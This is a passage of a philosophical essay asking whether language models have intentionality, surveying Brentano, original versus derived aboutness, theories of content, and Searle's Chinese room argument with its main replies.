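# Intentionality in machines: can the question be settled without knowing how minds produce it?

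## What intentionality is and what is asked about machines

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness. A belief that it is raining in Paris is about Paris and its weather, whereas Paris and the rain are not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines the term as the power of minds and mental states "to be about, to represent, or to stand ..." things, properties and states of affairs. A mental state's content is what it represents. The belief's content is that it is raining in Paris, and a hope or a fear could have the same content. Philosophers have studied this power since the 1870s without agreeing on how it arises. Now that computer programs write fluent prose, people also want to know whether such a program means what it prints, or thinks about anything at all.

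"Intentionality" is easily confused with "intention", which is the state of mind of someone who plans to do something. An intention to finish an article by Friday has intentionality because it is about the article, but memories and fears have intentionality too. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, points out that intentions are no more essential to the phenomenon than beliefs are. Whether a machine has intentionality is therefore a different question from whether it does things on purpose.

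Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of sentences. A place in a sentence is intensional if replacing the expression there with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. John may believe that the world's most famous sheep is famous without believing that Dolly is famous, although Dolly is that sheep. Reports of belief generally behave like this, and in 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed this behaviour as a test for intentionality. It is a poor test, because "The thick blue line on the map represents the St. Joseph River" reports a case of aboutness but seems to contain no intensional place, while statements about laws of nature are intensional and need not report any aboutness.

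### Brentano's three theses

The modern discussion starts from *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) by the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who wanted to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three theses in one passage of the book. The first is that mental states have objects, since whoever judges affirms or denies something, and whoever loves loves something. The second is that these objects have what Brentano, borrowing from medieval philosophers, called "intentional inexistence". The third is that all mental phenomena, and nothing else, have objects in this way, so having them defines the mental.

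Philosophers usually take the second thesis to be that the objects of thought need not exist, but this is a doubtful reading of the 1874 text. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, argues that "inexistence" there meant existence *in* the mental act, as a heard sound is present in the hearing of it, and had nothing to do with unreal things. It was not until a 1911 appendix that Brentano wrote that a thinker must exist but the thing thought of need not, and he went on to doubt whether thinking of something is a genuine relation. According to PhilPapers' *Brentano*, scholars have debated whether he changed his view between 1874 and 1911. Either way, later philosophers have worked with the 1911 claim.

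The third thesis makes two claims, that all mental states have intentionality and that only mental states do. Pains and vague gloom seem to be exceptions to the first claim. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) argues in reply that two pains that feel exactly alike, one in each hand, differ in where the sufferer feels them to be, and that this is a difference in what they are directed on. It concedes that the nagging quality of a toothache seems to be about nothing. The second claim matters for machines because, if it is true, a machine with intentionality has a mind. Books, maps and fuel gauges appear to refute this claim, since they are about things but have no minds. The usual defence is that their aboutness comes from people.

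### What any account has to explain

People can think about things that do not exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar if he had not existed, but Ponce de León could search for the fountain of youth even though there was no fountain. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, add that believing in Poseidon and believing in Santa Claus are different states of mind, even though neither exists. They reject the suggestion that the object of such a thought is an idea, which does exist, because someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and still lacks what he wants. And when the object is real, as with the belief that London is crowded, the belief is about the city, not anyone's idea of it. A theory that explains aboutness by contact with the object must therefore add something to account for thoughts whose object does not exist.

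People also think of a thing under one description and not under another. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman, Ava, who sees the planet and believes that Hesperus is shining, but takes Phosphorus to be some other planet and does not believe that Phosphorus is shining. Ava is not irrational, because she simply doesn't know that the two are the same planet. The German logician Gottlob Frege explained such cases in 1892 by distinguishing a name's reference, here the planet, from its sense, the way the name presents the planet. On his account, Ava's thoughts about Hesperus and Phosphorus have the same reference but different senses. Physical correlation is much coarser. If a law ties temperature to air pressure, a column of mercury that indicates the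 temperature also indicates the pressure, but a person can think about how warm it is without thinking of pressure.

Finally, one can be wrong. A walker who takes a coiled rope for a snake misrepresents the rope. Although a rope caused his thought, its content is still "snake", not "snake or rope", so the thought is false. Smoke is a sign of fire, but if a spectator runs for the exit because of smoke from a stage machine, the mistake is the spectator's, since the smoke itself misrepresents nothing. Many philosophers conclude that a state which could not misrepresent would not represent either, and this condition has been a problem for every attempt to explain aboutness through reliable connections between things.

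Desires fail in a different way from beliefs. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the shopper's list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has to change what is in the bag, but if the detective's list doesn't match, he has to change the list. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's. A full account of intentionality has to cover both kinds of failure, and so does any claim that a machine has goals as well as information.

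### Original and derived intentionality

Brentano's claim that only mental things have intentionality can be defended by distinguishing derived from original intentionality. A blue line on a map of South Bend, Indiana, is about a river because somebody drew it for that purpose and readers take it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The belief that the river is in flood seems to be different, since nobody has to interpret the belief for it to be about the river. Philosophers call this original intentionality, and some, including John Searle, call it intrinsic. Speaks defines it as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional phenomena. Brentano's claim then becomes that only mental things have original intentionality, so books and maps are not counterexamples.

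Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses a thermometer displaying 22°C as a standard example of derived intentionality. The reading is about the air only because designers and users interpret it that way, and a thermometer that reads wrong is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. This is plainly right about the numeral and the scale, which are human conventions. But the sensor's response to heat is not a convention and would continue if there were no people. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of intentionality on such connections, and on that theory a device that carries information has some degree of intentionality without an interpreter. So whether even this standard example is entirely derived depends on where one thinks intentionality comes from.

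Suppose that a language model prints the sentence "The river is in flood." The sentence resembles the map in that people gave its words their meanings and a person will read it, but no person composed it. Dennett and Haugeland describe an earlier version of this case, an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. They write that the system is a tool and that any meaning in it comes from the people whose purposes it serves, though a naive user might feel that someone was there. They extend the thought to every program and robot that anyone might build, and then remark that this persuasive theme "is not really an argument". The encyclopedia also differs from a language model in that the meaning of its answers can be traced back to the human authors who put the information there. A language model produces a new sentence after training on the work of millions of writers,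 none of whom had this river in mind.

Dennett denies that there is any original intentionality to contrast with the derived sort. His example is an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. The machine is shipped to Panama, where it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin it cannot tell from a quarter. If its new owners chose it for that job, the same state now counts as correct when a balboa drops in and as an error when a quarter does, even though only the machine's use has changed. Most philosophers will accept this about a drinks machine, but Dennett says the same about people. He holds that a shopping list kept in memory has exactly the same status as one on paper. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett, contends that his discussion fails to establish this for thoughts. The dispute bears on machines because the complaint that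 their aboutness is "merely derived" has force only if human thought has some other kind.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. At each of a series of layers, the network computes a new list for every token, using its current list and those of the tokens before it. From the last layer, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This quantity is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to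 the text and repeats. Developers usually train the network further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, but the lists computed at each layer, called internal states or activations, change with every text. If anything inside a language model represents the world, these activations are the obvious candidates.

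### Three questions about machines

The question of whether a machine has intentionality can be about its words, its internal states, or the machine as a thinker. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Philosophers disagree about whether the words a language model produces have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions determine what an utterance means. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners think she is talking about the equipment, yet what she said seems false, so her intention must have fixed its content. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any sound or mark could have carried any meaning. They argue that language models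 lack the necessary intentions, so their output is strictly meaningless, however useful readers find it. The philosopher Grindrod reaches the opposite conclusion using Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports his view that a model produces words by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world, and that this is enough for the words to have intentionality. The same paper objects that this would not entitle anyone to ascribe mental properties to the model. The objection is sound and does not depend on Millikan's theory, since a book contains meaningful sentences without having any thoughts.

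A network's internal states are a separate question from its output, because it could represent a chessboard internally while printing nonsense, or print good sense without representing the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that some internal states of language models can have truth conditions, meaning that the world could make them true or false. It does not infer that the models have beliefs, because a belief must also play the right part in a larger system, generally together with desires, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything like lasting goals. *Are language models rational?* (2024) denies that any of these states are beliefs, even if some of them represent the world. It argues that the states exist to help a language model to model text, so they succeed or fail by how well they fit the text, not by whether they are true. This argument is strongest for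 a network trained only on prediction. When developers then reward correct answers and working code, it is less clear that fit to the text is the only standard.

The most demanding of the three questions is whether the system itself thinks about things. Keshet holds that this requires states that are meaningful *for* the system, and that language models have none. He argues partly from their training, which he describes as next-token prediction, and partly from Searle's argument that handling symbols by rule does not amount to understanding. He declares himself neutral on what intentionality ultimately consists in, so he is attempting to answer the question without a full theory.

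An article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if someone established original intentionality in a computer, it would be natural to say that the computer had a mind. But it also mentions philosophers who look for the basis of intentionality in causal patterns that are not mental, and on their view there is a sense in which things without minds have original intentionality too. An experimenter who finds a state in a network that stands for the position of a chess piece has therefore learned something about the network's internal states, but needs a further premise about what makes a representation somebody's thought to conclude that the network is thinking about the piece.

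## The argument that a missing theory leaves the question open

A premise about what makes a representation somebody's thought is something a theory of content ought to supply. Philosophers have several theories of content and do not agree on any of them, so it is tempting to conclude that the question about machines will have to wait. In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The definition of intentionality mentions only what it does. A state has it if the state is about something, however that comes about.
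2. There is no accepted account of what produces it.
3. To know whether a machine has it, one must know what produces it.
4. So nobody yet knows whether a machine has it, and the question is undecided.

The French biophysicist Henri Atlan (1993) comes close to making this argument in *Projet et signification dans des réseaux d’automates* ("Purpose and meaning in networks of automata"). He considers the dispute over whether a computer that computes intelligent behaviour understands what it is doing. One side points out that a computer simulating digestion digests nothing. The other answers that a computer doing a calculation really is calculating, and that understanding is a kind of calculation. The computer understands if that is all understanding is, but only simulates understanding if the metabolism of living neurons is also required. Atlan concludes that nobody can decide between the two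 sides without knowing what understanding is in people.

This makes step 3 attractive, but step 1 fits badly with it. People also define a clock by what it does, so anyone can check whether a strange device keeps time without opening the case. If aboutness were like timekeeping, defining it by what it does would make it easier to recognize without a theory. The argument therefore depends on the unstated but plausible assumption that nobody can simply observe that a state is about something, as they can observe that a clock keeps time.

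### The state of the theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the second step by describing philosophers who deny that beliefs and desires exist, and others, including Dennett, who treat talk of them as a useful way of predicting behaviour. Those who think that intentionality is both real and physical have mostly tried to explain it in terms of things that are not mental. Dretske started from information, but his account has trouble explaining error. Millikan started from biological functions because a thing can fail to perform its function, much as a belief can be mistaken. But a heart has a function without being about anything, so function alone is not enough for intentionality. Davidson, Kripke, McDowell and Putnam expressed doubts about the whole programme. Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that failing to perform a biological function is a practical failure, which is different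 from being false.

Philosophers disagree about how much of intentionality has been explained. In a 2023 article, "Facing up to the hard problem of intentionality", Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget wrote that "not much progress has been made" towards a naturalistic explanation. Piccinini is more optimistic in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*. He thinks the most promising view is that mental states are internal representations with suitable roles and contents, and he credits it with several recent successes, including an account of how people can deliberately think of what is false or does not exist. On this account, the brain recombines representations it already has and keeps track of how far the result departs from its background simulation of the world. Yet he also writes that "much more remains to be done" before there is a complete and adequate account. He therefore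 accepts the second step of the argument only in the sense that the explanation is incomplete, not in the sense that there is none.

Mendelovici and Bourget replied in a comment on Piccinini's post. They agree that much work has gone into representation as brain scientists use the term, but they want an explanation of the aboutness people notice when they think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. The two may turn out to be the same thing, but they think anyone who says so has to argue for it rather than assume it.

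### What a verdict requires

A complete theory of intentionality would state a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for having it. Deciding whether a particular machine has intentionality requires less. We can conclude that it does if we find that it meets a condition we know to be sufficient, or that it doesn't if we find that it fails to meet one we know to be necessary.

An incomplete theory can therefore answer the question for some devices, though often only with a "yes" or only with a "no". Millikan claims that having a function is necessary for representing anything, but not that it is sufficient. If she is right, a device whose states have no functions represents nothing, but her claim alone cannot show that any device does represent something. Dretske proposes that a device carrying information has some degree of intentionality. If he is right, a great many devices have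 it, including fuel gauges, but we can conclude that a device lacks it only if we add that carrying information is the only way to have it.

Step 3 is false as it stands. In easy cases, one doesn't even need to know which condition is the right one. No serious theory of content implies that a bicycle has an opinion about the weather in Paris, so one can conclude that it has none without knowing which theory is true.

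A weaker version of the argument survives, however. Anyone who knows that a condition is sufficient or necessary for intentionality already knows part of a theory of it, and in the disputed cases those parts are disputed too. Piccinini is not worried about sufficiency, since whatever explains intentionality is sufficient for it. Mendelovici and Bourget accept this but reply that one must first show that the proposed basis does explain the everyday phenomenon. Their position is stronger, because a theorist who says "this is sufficient, because it is what my theory says intentionality is" has only repeated the theory.

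One sufficient condition for intentionality requires very little theory. People have intentionality, so if people are wholly physical, an exact physical duplicate of a person, with the same surroundings and the same sort of history, would have it too. Atlan's short version is that a machine can have intentionality because we, with our brains, are such machines. He calls this answer obvious but trivial. It settles whether any machine could have intentionality for those who accept that people are wholly physical and are willing to call a brain a machine. It doesn't help us decide whether a particular machine has it, because nobody supposes that every mechanism does. Atlan mentions stars, whirlpools and single living cells as things to which it would be hard to ascribe intentionality. He then asks which sorts of machine have it, and finds only the circular answer that they are those whose biochemistry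 allowed them to evolve brains like ours. He adds that this tells us little as long as we don't know how our brains produce intentionality.

In discussions of AI, it is easy to confuse the question of whether any machine could think with the question of whether today's language models do. Showing that some machine could think does nothing to show that a language model does, since a language model is not much like a brain. Showing that today's language models lack a necessary condition for thinking also does not show that all machines must lack it.

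### Superconductors and viruses

For 46 years, physicists found superconductors and told them apart from other metals without an accepted theory of how they worked. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its electrical resistance vanished at about 4.2 kelvin, or −269 °C. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found a second sign. A metal that becomes superconducting in a magnetic field pushes the field out of its interior, which a conductor with merely zero resistance would not do. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained that vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which move through the metal without losing energy.

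It happened again in 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, working for IBM near Zurich, saw the resistance of an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper begin to drop steeply at around 30 kelvin. They put the word "possible" in the title of their paper, since a drop in resistance can have other causes. Within months, they and other groups had also detected the expulsion of the magnetic field, and few physicists doubted the result after that. Physicists still dispute what binds the electrons together in these copper oxides, but part of the older theory carried over. In 1987 experimenters found that the magnetic flux through a ring of such a material comes in steps of h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. The 2 indicates that the electrons travel in pairs there too.

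The same signs can also support a negative answer. In 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories soon traced the material's sudden drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulfide, and its partial levitation to ordinary magnetism, which they could do without knowing how a room-temperature superconductor would work.

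All this was possible because physicists agreed on measurable signs, and it is unclear whether aboutness has any. The obvious candidates are the features that any account of aboutness has to explain, such as the possibility of error and the way a thought picks out its object under one description and not another. But things without thoughts show something like each of these. A heart can go wrong without being about anything. A compass is selective, in a weak way, about how one describes what it indicates. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it indicates where the North Pole is but not where polar bears live, even if they live at the Pole, because no law of nature ties the bears to the place. Mendelovici and Bourget make the general point that such abstract features can occur without intentionality, so finding them in a system doesn't show that it has any.

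Piccinini is more hopeful about brains. He thinks neuroscientists can observe neural representations and have decent methods for working out what neural activity represents. These methods are the closest anyone has come to proposing a way to measure intentionality. But they assume that a state with the right connections and the right role represents something in the way a thought does, and Mendelovici and Bourget say that assumption still needs an argument. Physicists face no similar doubt about whether zero resistance and an expelled magnetic field indicate superconductivity.

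Life is a less encouraging comparison. Long before they knew any biochemistry, people could tell that a dog is alive and a lump of granite is not. Viruses are harder to classify. A virus has genes and evolves by natural selection, but it has no metabolism of its own and can multiply only by infecting a cell. Biologists know a great deal about how viruses work. Wendell Stanley crystallized one in 1935, and in 2002 a group in New York State made infectious poliovirus starting from its published genetic sequence. Yet biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. NASA's working definition of life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, which excludes viruses if "self-sustaining" means managing without a host. Without that word, the definition would include them.

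Physicists agree about what counts as superconducting, although they don't know how the copper oxides do it. Ignorance of the mechanism, which step 3 treats as the obstacle, therefore need not be one. Not knowing what counts is more serious. Biologists know how viruses work and still disagree about what counts as living. Language models look more like viruses in this respect, since their developers can read every parameter and activation and the disagreement about aboutness continues. In people, fluent speech comes together with perception, bodily needs, a lasting memory and consciousness, so nobody has to decide which of these matters. A language model seems to have the fluent speech without most of the rest.

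Many biologists say that it matters little whether a virus is alive, and that "alive" is not a precise word. Someone who shares Dennett's view of intentionality could say the same about the hardest machine cases. Those who believe in original intentionality cannot accept this part of the comparison, because they hold that there is a fact about whether a thought is about Paris, regardless of how anyone uses the word "about".

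### Proof, knowledge and probability

Whether the question is "undecided" also depends on what would count as settling it. The most demanding standard is proof, a derivation of the answer from premises that no informed person rejects. Nobody has such a proof for machines or for other people. Yet people knew that their friends had thoughts before there were any theories of content, so we can infer little about machines in particular from the lack of a proof.

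Knowing something requires less than proving it. Physicists know that certain copper oxides superconduct, although every laboratory could conceivably have made the same mistake. To know whether a disputed machine has intentionality, we would need a condition that is in fact sufficient or necessary for intentionality, and good enough grounds for accepting that it is. A philosopher who says today that language models have no thoughts may be right. But it is hard to say he knows this if well-informed colleagues reject the condition he relies on and he has no decisive answer to them. The argument from a missing theory is strongest against such claims to knowledge.

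This argument is much weaker against a well-supported probability. A doctor can have good reason to think that a drug will probably help without knowing how it works, and evidence about a machine can likewise make one answer more likely than another. Someone can also consider a question undecided without giving both answers equal odds, as when a person who does not know whether there is life on Venus still thinks it very unlikely. But a probability is only as good as the reasons behind it, and here those include reasons for trusting one theory of content more than another, which are hard to find.

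### Atlan's networks and the limits of observation

The conclusion so far is only that nobody knows yet, but a stronger view is that nobody ever will. One widely read account of Atlan's work attributes such a view to him about self-organizing machines, which develop structures or abilities no one programmed into them. According to this account, their intentionality is undecidable in principle because nobody can make the inner experience of meaning and deciding coincide with an outside observation of a machine's behaviour. The account cites Atlan's *Ends and Meaning in Machine-Like Systems* (1992), but the abstract of that chapter does not mention undecidability. It makes the hopeful claim that meaning could arise in natural systems without anyone first setting them a goal.

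Atlan's 1993 article describes the experiments behind this hope. He and his colleagues simulated networks of a few hundred automata, simple units that are either on or off. Each unit's next state depends on the states of two neighbours, under a rule the experimenters had assigned at random. After a few dozen steps, the network usually settles into a pattern in which some units stay fixed and others keep oscillating. The experimenters then forced a sequence of 0s and 1s onto one unit. Some sequences stopped an oscillating unit elsewhere in the network. These sequences shared a partly repeating pattern, with some positions fixed and others free to vary. In effect, the network was sorting sequences by whether they fit this pattern, a criterion nobody had given it.

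But Atlan denies that the network itself recognizes anything. He writes that describing it as a pattern recognizer is an interpretation by the observer, who projects onto it what people do when they recognize patterns. That remark is the best support in his work for the undecidability claim. If every description of a machine as meaning something comes from an observer, it is hard to see what observation could show that the meaning belongs to the machine.

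He does not draw that conclusion, and looks instead for what the network lacks. One thing is the ability to observe itself. He imagines an ape that reshapes a bone and then happens to dig a hole with it. If its brain stores the whole sequence, the sight of a hole may later call up the steps that led to one, and a past effect then works as a goal. Another thing the network lacks is an endless capacity for new interpretations. To describe this capacity Atlan uses a measure called sophistication, which he developed with Moshe Koppel. The shortest complete description of a sequence S consists of a program P and data D, and its length is

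H(S) = min(|P| + |D|).

The sophistication of a sequence S is the length of the program P that produces it, not counting the data P is applied to. For example, the program "double each digit" produces the sequence 001111000000110011 from the data 011000101. A long random sequence has a long description but almost no sophistication, because its program is just "print" and the rest is data. Atlan suggests that human interpretation may be close to infinitely sophisticated, and that if engineers built machines whose behaviour also appeared close to infinitely sophisticated, we could ask whether they experience meaning as we do.

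Atlan does not discuss a difficulty with this proposal. A finite program could have produced any finite record of behaviour, so observation could never establish that a machine's sophistication was infinite. The same is true of a person, whose life is also finite. That is presumably why Atlan speaks only of *apparently* infinite sophistication, but a very long program could also produce that sign.

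His later work does not treat the matter as closed. In *Emergence of intentional procedures in self-organizing neural networks*, Atlan and Louzoun (2010) looked for conditions under which networks could set goals for themselves and achieve them. The argument that the question is undecidable in principle is also weak. I cannot make my experience coincide with an outside observation of my neighbour or of a machine, yet I know that my neighbour thinks about things. The gap between experience and observation rules out a certain kind of proof. To rule out knowledge as well, one would have to add that machines differ from neighbours in a relevant way, and specifying that difference requires part of a theory.

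### McGinn and the limits of human understanding

The British philosopher Colin McGinn gives a different reason for thinking that the theory will never come. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he argued that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, and that human minds may be unable to form a concept of it. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form a concept of that property, as a monkey cannot form a concept of the electron. In his view, introspection makes people aware of their experiences but not of the brain processes behind them. They can perceive the brain, but only as a thing in space, and he argued that theorizing from what we perceive would only ever lead to more properties of that sort. He concluded that neither method can show how the brain produces consciousness. His main subject was consciousness, but he thought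 that the aboutness of conscious experience raised the same problem.

Dennett replied, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that the comparison with monkeys fails. A monkey doesn't puzzle over electrons because it cannot understand the question, whereas people understand the question about minds and brains well enough to write books on it. This difference doesn't show that people can find the answer, since they can ask questions they will never answer. A more damaging objection is that scientists can theorize from several sources at once. Owen Flanagan, in *Consciousness Reconsidered* (1992), recommended studying people's reports of their experience, psychological experiments and the brain together, and revising the findings from each in light of the others. Physics also gives reason to doubt that theories lead only to more of what we perceive, because quantum states are unlike anything anyone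 has seen.

Even if McGinn is right, his conclusion would only make step 2 permanent. Step 3 would still be needed to show that we can't settle whether machines think. People could still discover which brain processes accompany thoughts about things, just as surgeons learned to use ether long before anyone could explain anaesthesia. They could also be confident that a machine had such thoughts if it copied those processes closely enough. A language model does not copy them, so to judge it from findings about brains, we would have to know which of its many differences from a brain affect aboutness. McGinn thinks we may never have that kind of knowledge.

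## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a computer program is not enough to produce intentionality. This is the best-known argument against thinking computers, and it tries to do without any knowledge of which features of the brain matter. Searle did not claim to know how brains produce intentionality. If his claim about programs needs no theory of the brain, we may not need one to conclude that computers lack intentionality.

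### The Chinese room

Searle argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers only as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they say no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give answers like this because it contained a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

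Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside hand him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third batch, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and the rules "the program". In time his Chinese answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories just as well. He understands the English stories, but the Chinese still means nothing to him. He argues that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

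The Chinese room is less far-fetched than it used to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment in 2001 because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was still close to science fiction. Language models now converse fluently in Chinese, and every step of their computation is arithmetic that a person could in principle do by hand. Each parameter of a typical model takes part in about two operations per token, so at one operation per second, the man in the room would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token from a model with 100 billion parameters.

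Searle's thought experiment doesn't need a theory of understanding because it offers a counterexample to the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. Similarly, a lump of pyrite shows that being yellow and shiny is not enough to be gold. A prospector can know this without any chemistry, as long as he has some way of telling that the lump isn't gold. Searle's argument relies on the man in the room knowing that he doesn't understand Chinese.

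### Two propositions and three consequences

In the abstract of the paper, Searle states two propositions and draws three consequences from them:

1. Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.
2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. So the brain cannot produce intentionality just by running a program (from 1 and 2).
4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain (from 1).
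5. So nobody can create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. One would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers (from 2 and 4).

Searle assumes the first proposition as an empirical fact and uses the room to support the second. Even if both are true, they do not show that any particular computer lacks intentionality, because something whose program does not give it intentionality may still have it for another reason. Searle accepts this about people, who he thinks also instantiate any number of programs. To conclude that a particular computer understands nothing, one needs the further premise that nothing else about it produces understanding. Only the fourth proposition could help support that premise, because it is the only one that states a necessary condition for intentionality.

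### Syntax and semantics

Searle gave a shorter version of the argument, without the room, in a 1984 book and again in *Scientific American* in 1990. It has three premises, which he came to call axioms. The first is that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, which means that their rules apply to symbols because of their shapes, whatever the symbols mean. The second is that minds have mental contents, or semantics. The third is that syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. It follows that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

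Searle's argument depends mainly on the axiom that syntax does not suffice for semantics. The room is meant to support this axiom, but *Searle*, a set of teaching notes from SIUE, gives a more direct reason, which is that the same syntactic system admits of infinitely many interpretations. A string of 0s and 1s can stand for a bank balance or a shade of blue, and the rules for manipulating it are the same in either case. This is a good reason to deny that shapes and rules alone fix a meaning, but a weaker reason to deny that the states of a working machine have one, since a machine also has a history and surroundings.

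Several critics have objected that a running computer is more than syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is silly because a recipe on paper differs from what a cook does with it, just as a program on a shelf differs from a machine running it. Searle's partial answer was that whatever further causal properties one machine has, somebody can run the same program on another machine that lacks them, so those properties cannot belong to the program. But all machines running the program share at least a pattern of causes, in which each state leads to certain others depending on the input. The axiom doesn't rule out that such a pattern could be enough for understanding. To rule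 that out, Searle has to go back to the room, where the man and his papers go through the same pattern.

In the 1990s he went further and argued that syntax itself exists only relative to an observer. He said one could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor if some pattern in their movements matched the program's structure. On this view, there is no fact about which program a computer is running apart from how people interpret it, and so no fact about whether running it produces a mind. Chalmers and Ned Block replied that a computer, unlike the wall, would have gone through different states in the right way if its input had been different. That difference seems real, and it doesn't depend on an observer.

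### The systems reply

The most common objection is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers by letting the man memorize the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

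That last step is doubtful, because something inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. For example, the philosopher Jack Copeland suggests that parts of the brain may solve tensor equations so that someone can catch a cricket ball, although the catcher could not solve one on paper. David Cole and Block argued that memorizing the program would produce something like two people in one head. Cole imagines questioning Searle in Chinese about his height, his breakfast and his attitude to Mao. The answers would express memories and opinions that are not Searle's. If anyone understood the questions, it would be somebody else, so Searle's failure to understand them does not show that nobody does.

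Searle had considered a version of this and replied that the man's two subsystems are not even remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. If they were, he saw no principled way to deny that his stomach understands, since it also processes information at some level of description.

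This is a fair reply to anyone who insists that the system must understand Chinese, but it doesn't answer a critic who says only that Searle hasn't shown that the system doesn't. His description of the Chinese subsystem also assumes what he needs to prove, because his opponents think that following enough rules of the right kind could amount to knowing what a hamburger is. Stevan Harnad and the physicist Roger Penrose have sided with Searle here, while Tim Maudlin thinks he never adequately answered the two-minds version. The man can tell us only that *he* doesn't understand. Neither side can say whether anything else in the room does without an account of what understanding requires, which the experiment was supposed to make unnecessary.

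### The robot reply

Another objection is that the computer needs a body, and that its symbols would mean something if it were in a robot that could see and handle hamburgers with a camera and limbs. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this objection concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before. He concludes that neither he nor the robot has any of the relevant intentional states.

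Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who had done much to develop the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a robot might have beliefs if the right causal connections linked its symbols to the world. Fodor said that a man sitting in the robot's head and passing symbols along is not the right connection, but that this doesn't show that no connection would work. He admitted that nobody knew which connections were right.

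Fodor has the stronger argument here. We can infer no more about the robot from the man's ignorance of the camera than we could about the room from his ignorance of Chinese. However, the robot reply does not refute Searle's second proposition. If symbols need connections to the world to have content, then the program by itself does not give them content, and Searle was right about that, though he can no longer use the proposition against machines that have such connections.

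### The brain-simulator reply

Another objection is that a program could simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories. If the speaker understands them, it seems that the machine must too. Searle calls this an odd defence of strong AI, whose whole appeal was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He responds by imagining that the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to the program until the Chinese answers come out at the end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the pipes reproduce the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's ability to produce intentional states.

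The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument has changed here. In the original room, Searle could rely on knowing what he himself understood. Now he relies on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand anything, and someone looking at brain tissue might have the same intuition about it.

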